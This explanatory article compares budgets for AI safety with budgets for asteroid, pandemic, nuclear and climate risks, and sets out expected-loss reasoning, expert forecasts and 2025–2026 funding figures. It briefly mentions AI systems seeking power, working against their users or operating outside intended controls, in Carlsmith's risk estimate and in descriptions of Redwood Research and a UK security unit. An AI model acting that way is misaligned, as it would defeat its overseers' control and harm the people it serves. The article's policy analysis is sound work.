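# Spending on AI risk compared with spending on other low-probability catastrophes

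## The comparison and the ideas behind it

Governments, companies and private donors pay for work to prevent global catastrophes, events that would kill a large part of humanity or do comparable damage worldwide. The usual list includes asteroid strikes, nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and disasters involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several also carry existential risk, the probability of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Since about 2000, lawyers, economists and philosophers have compared the budgets for these dangers, usually to argue that at least one budget is far too small.

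The amount spent on each danger has no obvious connection with how likely or how bad people think it is. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety, meaning work to reduce catastrophic harm from AI. That is about three times NASA's budget for planetary defence, which covers finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them. But it is a tiny fraction of the money invested in building more capable AI and the data centres that run it.

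Arguments about such figures usually make one of three comparisons. Some compare spending on one catastrophe with spending on others, to see whether it matches the risk. Others compare AI safety spending with AI investment, to see whether precaution is keeping up with the technology. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh expects precaution to lag because a company that builds a more capable model collects the profit, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to rivals and future generations. The third comparison, with everyday consumption such as ice cream or the running costs of a hamburger restaurant, is the easiest to remember but the weakest evidence.

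These comparisons go out of date. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments were $168 million as recently as 2024, so an older claim that the world spends less on AI safety than on some other cause may no longer be true.

### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

Most serious comparisons start from expected loss, which is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who wrote widely on the economics of law, explained in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) how this helps decide which precautions are worth having. He used the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, which is an average of 2,500 a year. Protection costs money every year, so its cost should be weighed against the annual expected loss, not the full death toll. By that test, sirens and public education are probably worthwhile, but moving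 whole populations away from the coast mostly isn't.

Comparing lives with budgets also requires a price. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and $10 million is the value. The number prices small reductions in risk across many people; it does not say what a particular person is worth. Agencies get it by asking people what they would pay, or by watching what they do, for instance how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

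Average annual deaths can hide the risk of a rare but enormous catastrophe. The US National Research Council considered asteroids in 2010 and, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022), described a loss of roughly 100 lives a year as probably "trivial in the general scheme of things". Nearly all of that average comes from very rare impacts that could kill billions, an example of tail risk, which is the small probability of an outcome far worse than the expected one. A passage in the council's report, National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), nevertheless compares dangers by average deaths alone. It sets at most 91 asteroid deaths a year against at least 150,000 from climate change, and calls for resources "commensurate with the relative threat". By that measure, climate change deserves more than 1,600 times as much money as asteroids. Someone who cares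 mainly about the survival of civilisation would want to know how much of each total comes from such extreme outcomes, which the two averages don't show.

### How the comparison developed

In an early version of this comparison, *Risks of Hazardous Waste Sites versus Asteroid and Comet Impacts* (Gerrard, 2000) found that the United States spent about $6 billion a year cleaning up contaminated sites and about $3 million a year detecting asteroids and comets. The sites posed quite small current health risks, while impacts would kill an average of about 4,000 people a year over a million years. Gerrard attributed the gap to several factors rather than simple error. He argued that cleanup protects people not yet born, the public fears toxic chemicals far more than impacts, humans cause the contamination, and cleanup has more political supporters. He concluded that a modest increase in the asteroid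 budget would greatly improve the chance of spotting a threatening object in time.

Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) was the first systematic comparison of this kind. He examined asteroids, bioterrorism, abrupt climate change and a hypothetical particle accelerator accident that would destroy the Earth. He also considered superintelligent machines, but left them out of the comparison because the danger would need decades of scientific advance, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book.

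Posner mainly used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. An ordinary analysis multiplies a loss by its probability to decide how much to spend. Posner instead divided actual annual spending by the loss and treated the result as the probability implied by that spending. If the real probability is much higher than the implied one, society is spending too little. The table gives three of his cases, with Parson's corrections and comments.

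| Catastrophe | Annual US spending, early 2000s | Loss | Annual probability implied by the spending | Estimate of the actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2 km across, killing 1.5 billion people | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | about 1 in 800 million | about 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Bioterrorist attack killing 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year (Parson's guess) |
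| Abrupt climate change, with a permanent 20% loss of US output | about $2 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000, or about 1 in 10,000 after corrections | 0.1% to several percent over a century |

Posner concluded that society should do substantially more about all of his risks. The asteroid row supports him best, since the implied and estimated probabilities differ by a factor of about 3,000. His case is weakest in the climate row, where the book printed 1 in 388,000 because of an arithmetic error. After Parson corrected the error and included spending on energy technology, the existing budget looked roughly right, or at most ten times too small.

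The results also depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. For risks below one in a million a year, Posner cut that value about a hundredfold, to $50,000. At that value, human extinction from a 10-kilometre asteroid would cost $600 trillion, and the $4 million budget matches the actual odds fairly well. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. At the usual value, the same budget looks about a hundred times too small.

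Posner reached a similar conclusion about asteroids by a different method, described in Reason's *Earth Killers From Outer Space*. If an average American would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, she should be willing to pay $3.50 to avoid the risk of dying in a civilisation-threatening impact, which was about 1 in 2 million a year, or a twentieth as large. Across 280 million Americans, that comes to about $1 billion a year, compared with the $4 million NASA was spending. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, used Posner's figures of a $3 quadrillion loss and a 1-in-250,000 probability, which give an expected loss of $12 billion a year, and found that the $50 million budget at the time was still much too low.

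Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), argued that preventing human extinction could be worth a great deal even if its probability is very low, because the value includes all future human lives, whereas Posner had mostly counted people alive today. Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence as an example. This was an advance on comparing totals because it showed what a given sum would buy. But Shulman and Thornley object that he valued the benefits by counting future generations, then appealed to spending thresholds that governments had set for ordinary programmes. They argue that a government that funded everything that passes such a test would soon be spending more than most of its citizens would accept.

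The comparisons with everyday spending come mainly from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argued that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom, and that safeguarding the future is the central task of our time. He used budgets to show how little was being done. The body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, while an average McDonald's restaurant cost $2.8 million to run. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an interview with Ord for the 80,000 Hours podcast, add that the body had four employees. Ord also observed that the world spent billions of dollars on making AI more capable and only tens of millions on making it safe. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that humanity spends more on ice cream than on protecting its long-term future.

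These comparisons show that the money exists. The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018, so the world can afford a few million dollars for a weapons treaty. The comparisons are a less reliable guide to how much is spent on reducing the risks. The treaty's support unit is one small office, and the United States alone was spending about $2 billion a year on biodefence when Posner wrote. The ice cream comparison holds only if we count just the money spent with humanity's survival in view, because spending on clean energy, which also lowers the chance of extreme warming, is far larger than the ice cream market. Ord's figure for global AI safety spending is also out of date, since a single funder now commits more than ten times as much. His recommendation to raise the convention's budget to $80 million a year is a better guide to his thinking than the hamburger comparison, because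 it is a claim about what the office could usefully do.

### What a budget comparison leaves open

Economics offers a standard reason to expect a large gap between the danger of a global catastrophe and spending to prevent it. Protection from such a catastrophe is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from the benefit, so each person is tempted to let others pay. If an asteroid defence costs $500 million and is worth $3.50 to each of 280 million Americans, it is well worth building, but each of them is better off if the rest pay for it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution calls asteroid deflection a true public good for all of humanity, with free riding on a worldwide scale. The problem is worse because future generations would gain the most and cannot contribute. Still, the theory predicts only a tendency. In 2022, Axios reported, Congress was pressing NASA to spend $55 million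 more on asteroids than the agency had requested.

One has to decide which spending counts before interpreting a gap. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that Posner's figure of $2 billion for bioterrorism left out intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and medical research that would help in an outbreak. The magazine guessed that, with those included, American spending implied an annual probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which made it much harder to argue that the country was spending too little. That guess may be generous, since most of the added money would have been spent anyway. But the choice of what to count changed the result by a factor of 50 or more. Spending on AI safety is also hard to define, because much safety work also improves products.

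Donors often treat a problem's neglectedness, meaning how little is already being spent on it, as a reason to give, because they expect the next dollar to do more. An extra $1 million adds about 70 percent to a budget of $1.4 million and 0.1 percent to a budget of $1 billion. The inference is reasonable when donors fund the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for later money. It fails when a field is small because there is little useful to buy, or when something other than money is scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth and that there are more promising projects than people available to work on them.

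What matters for the next decision is the marginal return, the risk reduction that the next dollar buys. Suppose a $100 million telescope finds 900 of 1,000 dangerous asteroids, and a second one at the same price finds 50 of the remainder. The average cost is about $210,000 per asteroid, but the second telescope costs $2 million for each one it finds. Posner's method looks only at totals, and Parson worked out when that is safe. Let *E* be annual spending, *L* the loss and *P* the yearly probability, and suppose that spending lowers the probability according to *P* = *k*/*E*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how well the spending works. Society does best when it minimises spending plus expected loss, *E* + *PL*. At that point the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives

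*E* = *a* × *P* × *L*.

Posner's rule that spending should equal expected loss is correct only if *a* is 1, meaning that a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 1 percent. If *a* is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of the expected loss. If no available measure would help, it is zero, however bad the catastrophe would be. If a cheap measure would eliminate the danger, the right budget is only what that measure costs. Parson still accepted the conclusion about asteroids, because a thousandfold gap leaves a lot of room for error, but he objected that the method doesn't show how much more to spend, or on what. Some dangers have remedies that involve little spending. For example, the only evident way to rule out an accelerator accident is to stop or restrict the research.

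Shulman and Thornley estimated that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They judged that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting for the delay gives a benefit of $646 billion, which exceeds the cost even when only American lives are counted. The valuation is conservative and the arithmetic is standard, but the result depends on the 0.1-point estimate, which they defend as a modest assumption but do not derive from evidence about the individual measures.

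A programme can pass such a test without being the best use of the money. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses an argument by Alexandrie and Eden that preventing certain other shocks to the population can be exactly as valuable as preventing extinction, even if one counts all future generations. If so, a donor might do more good elsewhere even if work on extinction risk is as valuable as its advocates claim.

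## Estimates of how likely each catastrophe is

Comparing what is spent on a catastrophe with the expected loss from it requires an estimate of how likely it is. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters and tracking objects in orbit. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters have few or no past cases to count, so estimates of their likelihood come from asking people what they think.

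### What physical records show

The economist Judith Chevalier uses asteroids to test claims about how much society would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Citing a NASA plan, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, puts the chance of a local mass-casualty strike at about 1 in 20,000 a year. The chance of an impact that NASA would describe as causing "possible collapse of civilization" is about 1 in 700,000 a year. To get the chance per century, take the probability of getting through 100 years without the event and subtract it from 1:

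1 − (1 − 1/700,000)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.00014, or 0.014%.

The chance of an asteroid strike with global effects is about 1 in 7,000 per century, and the chance of a local strike is 0.5% per century. Most local strikes would miss any given country. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating it, through either a global or a local strike, at about 2.4 in a million.

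Ord argued in *The Precipice* that the risk of extinction from natural causes must be low because our species has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If that risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been roughly 1 in 500 million. If it had been 1 in 10,000 per century, Ord's figure for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together, the chance would have been about 82%. The argument doesn't apply to dangers that people created recently. It is also weaker for natural pandemics because air travel now spreads disease much faster, although medicine has improved too.

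Pandemics have a long historical record, but no recent pandemic has reached the scale of a global catastrophe. Covid, the biggest in a century, may have killed more than 25 million people, according to Ord's talk *The Precipice Revisited*. That is about 0.3% of humanity, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of all people would be some 30 times as deadly. Estimates of the probability of such a pandemic therefore rest mostly on judgement, even when the pathogen is natural.

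### Ord's estimates

Ord's book contains the best-known estimates for all these dangers. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, including a permanent dystopia, over the next 100 years. He gave 1 in 10 to AI that pursues goals in conflict with human values, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 to natural ones. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported that he gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. His total was 1 in 6, which also covers other dangers, including ones nobody has foreseen.

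These estimates are the judgements of one philosopher, Toby Ord, after years of study. Ord meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The total assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risks. Ord thought the danger would be about twice as great without that effort.

In his later talk, Ord said he now considered climate risk lower and nuclear risk higher, but he gave no new numbers. Emissions are now well below the worst of the standard scenarios. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk from climate change had come from the roughly 1-in-6 chance that the true value was above 4.5°C. For nuclear risk, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a likely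 new arms race.

Ord found that some developments had lowered pandemic and AI risk while others had raised them. Companies had developed Covid vaccines within a year, but AI could help more people make dangerous pathogens. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from text, but the largest technology companies were now racing to build them.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

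The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

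The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Neither group changed the other's views much during four months of discussion, despite prizes for persuasive arguments. The journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports the same result.

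The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that about 30 AI experts gave median estimates of 12% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction. The medians for the 88 superforecasters who answered were 2.13% and 0.38%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4%, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction, at 0.074%.

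Neither group is a neutral panel. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Nobody has shown that people who are good at predicting next year's elections are also good at predicting events as far away as 2100.

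Because nobody can check such forecasts for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The best at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the probability of extinction at 0.24% instead of 3%, but they were only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, so the result may reflect familiarity with a small social circle more than accuracy.

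The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. In the institute's separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Experts who have already considered the question are probably less easily swayed, but the very small probabilities in this field are less reliable than their precision suggests.

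When the forecasters were asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin in 2022, before AI safety spending grew several-fold.

### How the AI estimates have moved

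In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question had no deadline, and disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years. The means are far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity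 Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

The newest expert forecasts come from a standing panel described by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, who recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, the same threshold as in the tournament. They gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians, shown here beside the 2022 answers:

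| AI catastrophe by | AI experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

Experts' long-run estimate has not clearly risen since 2022, although AI has advanced enormously. The most likely reason is that the newer panel draws on a wider range of people. The rapid scenario also deserves more weight than it did in 2022. In that scenario, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

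In a follow-up survey to the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By those forecasters' reasoning, the higher figures apply for anyone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain by 2070.

Estimates of the risk from AI have risen modestly on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. When the institute wrote up the tournament, Metaculus users put the chance that an AI failure would wipe out more than 95% of humanity by 2100 at 1.9%. By March 2026, they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that, according to the updated text of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

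Other recent surveys are harder to use. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question. Since the models learned from human writing on the subject, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

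### The estimates on one scale

The next table gives the chance of each outcome per century. It extends forecasts that end in 2100 to a full century by assuming the same risk every year. For example, a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe over the 78 years after 2022 becomes 1 − 0.96<sup>100/78</sup>, or 5.1%. The assumption is crude for AI, but the adjustment is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters. Ord's figures have a separate column because he estimates existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

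| Danger | Who estimated it | Mass death (over 10% of people) | Extinction | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, possible collapse of civilisation | Chevalier, from NASA | 0.014% | – | – |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | Superforecasters | 0.064% | 0.0055% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemic | Superforecasters | 1.3% | 0.0023% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters | 1.0% | 0.013% | 3.3% |
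| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 5.1% | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| Extreme warming | – | – | – | 0.1% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.7% | 0.49% | 10% |
| AI | AI experts, 2022 | 15% | 3.8% | – |
| AI | Expert panel, 2026 | 2.7% (slow) to 13% (rapid) | – | – |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 11% | 1.3% | 17% |

The asteroid row covers a possible collapse of civilisation, which might not kill a tenth of humanity. The pandemic rows come from a one-off survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion of pathogens would spread dangerous information. The warming row is nearly empty because Ord's estimate covers only existential catastrophe and the tournament's results don't include a separate one for climate. Parson's range for abrupt climate change was for a lasting economic loss, a much milder event.

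The choice of column can reverse a comparison. Engineered pandemics look slightly less likely than natural ones to cause mass death, but more than five times as likely to cause extinction. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is about 250 times the superforecasters' extinction estimate, far more than his broader definition can plausibly explain.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a 1% chance of extinction from AI over the next two decades as a benchmark. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose medians were 5% or 10% depending on the question, as a reason to take the risk seriously. His benchmark is close to the estimate from the tournament's AI experts, who gave 1.1% by 2050, but more than 30 times the superforecasters' 0.03%.

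### Why the AI range is so wide

Astronomers can check estimates of asteroid risk against craters and a growing catalogue of objects. They can also determine whether a particular asteroid is a threat, as they did with 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025 before they ruled out a threat. Posner's figure of 1 in 250,000 a year for a civilisation-threatening impact is within a factor of three of Chevalier's, although the estimates were made two decades apart. The consequences are less certain than the frequency, because nobody has seen how a modern society copes with such an impact.

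Estimating the risk from AI requires combining several judgements about unprecedented events. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose calculation Hadshar sets out, gave a 65% chance that advanced AI able to plan and act strategically becomes feasible by 2070. He then gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to deploy it, 40% that it would be much harder to build safely than to build in an attractive but dangerous form, and 65% that it would seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The product of these is about 14%, and further steps bring the chance of existential catastrophe down to 5%. Lowering each of the first four probabilities by a quarter would cut the 14% by more than two-thirds, and no existing data could show which set of probabilities was right.

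Estimates also differ because people have different knowledge and temperaments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In the tournament, those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that general pessimism explains part of the gap. Self-selection can raise estimates further. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the talks was around 50%.

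People still disagree about the risk after working through it together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which the concerned group put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Some individual estimates fall outside that range. The AI scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, while the heads of several leading AI companies have given figures of 10–25%, according to Growiec and Prettner. The sceptical group's figure is roughly ten times the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact over the same period, but LeCun's is about the same or lower.

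## Budget records: AI safety

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how much is spent on making it safer. Finding the total takes some work because donors announce commitments in blog posts and job advertisements, governments' financial years start in different months, and funders don't all count the same things as AI safety.

Donors committed about $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably commit about $1.8 billion in 2026. The British and American governments' main AI safety bodies have a combined budget of about $90 million a year. These figures exclude AI companies' internal spending on safety.

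### The largest donor

About 70% of the donor money in 2025 came through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Funding for technical research on making AI systems safe grew fastest. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when the staff made over 200 grants in the area. Better models had made safety experiments more practical, and by early 2025 the staff thought the field lacked money and talent more than it lacked promising lines of research. They invited proposals on a detailed list of topics and simplified grant approval. Funding for the rest of the AI safety portfolio,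 which includes security and training people for the field, grew from $122 million to $194 million.

In the same letter, dated March 2026, the organisation's chief executive wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Staff had limited time, and he wanted some of them to help start new organisations, which at first takes far more work per dollar than giving more to existing ones. But within months the organisation was on track to nearly triple its commitments. Since the largest funder misjudged its own giving by so much, other donors' plans for the year also deserve some caution.

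The grants that Coefficient Giving lists publicly for 2025 add up to about $400 million, compared with the $351 million the organisation reports. The higher figure includes all listed grants from two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, and the second can pay for work on other dangers. It omits any grants that the organisation keeps private. The $351 million covers what the organisation describes as technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, so it may leave out some policy work that the public list includes. It is the better figure for measuring growth because the organisation reports 2024, 2025 and 2026 on the same basis.

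### Commitments are not yet spending

A commitment is a promise of money that the recipient may take years to spend. Several of the big grants that Coefficient Giving announced in 2026 cover multiple years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three. Spread evenly, those two grants pay for about $58 million of work a year, but they add $138 million to the commitments for 2026.

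When a funder is growing quickly, its commitments in a given year can far exceed what recipients spend. If recipients spent half of every grant in the year of the commitment and half in the next, Coefficient Giving's money would have paid for about $260 million of work in 2025 and would pay for about $675 million in 2026, compared with commitments of $351 million and $1 billion. The real pattern is surely less regular, but spending in 2026 is probably well below $1 billion, and some of the increase will appear in spending only in 2027 and 2028.

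The grants have also become much bigger. Most of the organisation's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It will work on rigorous methods of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A single grant of that size can noticeably change a year's total.

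### Other donors

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. A running total on its website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If the second half of the year resembles the first, Longview would direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026.

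The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but might give $250 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is the least certain of the large ones. By the summer the foundation had announced $130 million in grants, and it planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes that year. The $250 million is a guess at the share for its "AI resilience" programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. A strict definition of AI safety would therefore exclude part of the money.

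Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to donate $100 million in 2026. It also supports animal welfare and work on democracy, and some of the $100 million may go to those causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million through 89 grants in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million through 27 grants in 2025 and may spend twice as much in 2026.

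A few small funds gave roughly $19 million in 2025 and may give $30 million in 2026. The largest, Lightcone Commons, started in 2026 with about $20 million. Including them, the donor total for 2025 is about $505 million, or about $550 million with the higher figure for Coefficient Giving. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion.

Some of this money appears twice. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into Lightcone Commons, and another small fund makes grants through the online platform Manifund. This overlap can't be very large, because even if bigger donors had already reported every dollar from the small funds, removing the repeats would reduce the total by $19 million for 2025 and $30 million for 2026. Advisers could cause more overlap, because a donor and the adviser who recommended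 a grant may both report it.

Adding the funding that recipients announce to the funding that donors announce would count some money twice. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so much of that money is already in the donors' totals.

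Forecasts are a bigger source of error than double counting. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing beyond what they had reported by the summer, the 2026 total would fall to about $1.5 billion, which is still about three times the 2025 total. The claim that donors have greatly increased their commitments therefore doesn't depend on the weakest estimates, but it does depend on Coefficient Giving reaching its $1 billion.

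### The British government

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models and studies how to reduce their risks. The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give the institute £66 million for the financial year starting in April 2025, then £60 million a year until 2030. The £60 million a year was meant to maintain the institute's existing work. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* then raised the first year's budget to £69 million, or about $93 million at the rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

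The ministry has no comparable figure for the year before, because its accounts treat the institute as new in April 2025. The institute began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so the missing figure doesn't mean the government spent nothing. The plan for the year from April 2026 was 13% below the previous year's revised budget, while donors were more than tripling their commitments.

The government changed course in the autumn, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million as a single sum. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it spent everything in one year, its budget for that year would be £180 million. Adding the £120 million to the 2026 budget would mix a pledge with annual spending.

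The headline figure for the package is even less useful as a measure of AI safety spending. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The package included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. Together with the money for the institute, that comes to £160 million, less than a quarter of the package. Another £165 million is for using AI against biological threats and fits better with spending on pandemics. About £150 million is for cyber defence, which also protects hospitals and businesses from ordinary hackers.

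Britain also funds outside researchers through the institute's Alignment Project. The project's funding reached over £27 million after contributions from OpenAI (£5.6 million), Microsoft and others, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding the full amount to the government total would include company money and might count part of the institute's budget twice.

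UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, or about £400 million a year. Its priorities include explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop, but most of the strategy aims to turn AI research into useful products and services. UKRI doesn't list safety spending separately, but even 5% of the total would be £20 million a year, a third of the institute's planned budget. Counting all of UKRI's AI funding as safety spending would make the government figure several times too high.

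### The US government

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's budget office put the centre's funding at $11 million. Either way, the centre gets about an eighth as much as the British institute.

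The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026). The same request would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The centre's planned work includes testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. It is also supposed to speed up innovation and help American AI spread around the world, so even the $11 million is not purely AI safety spending.

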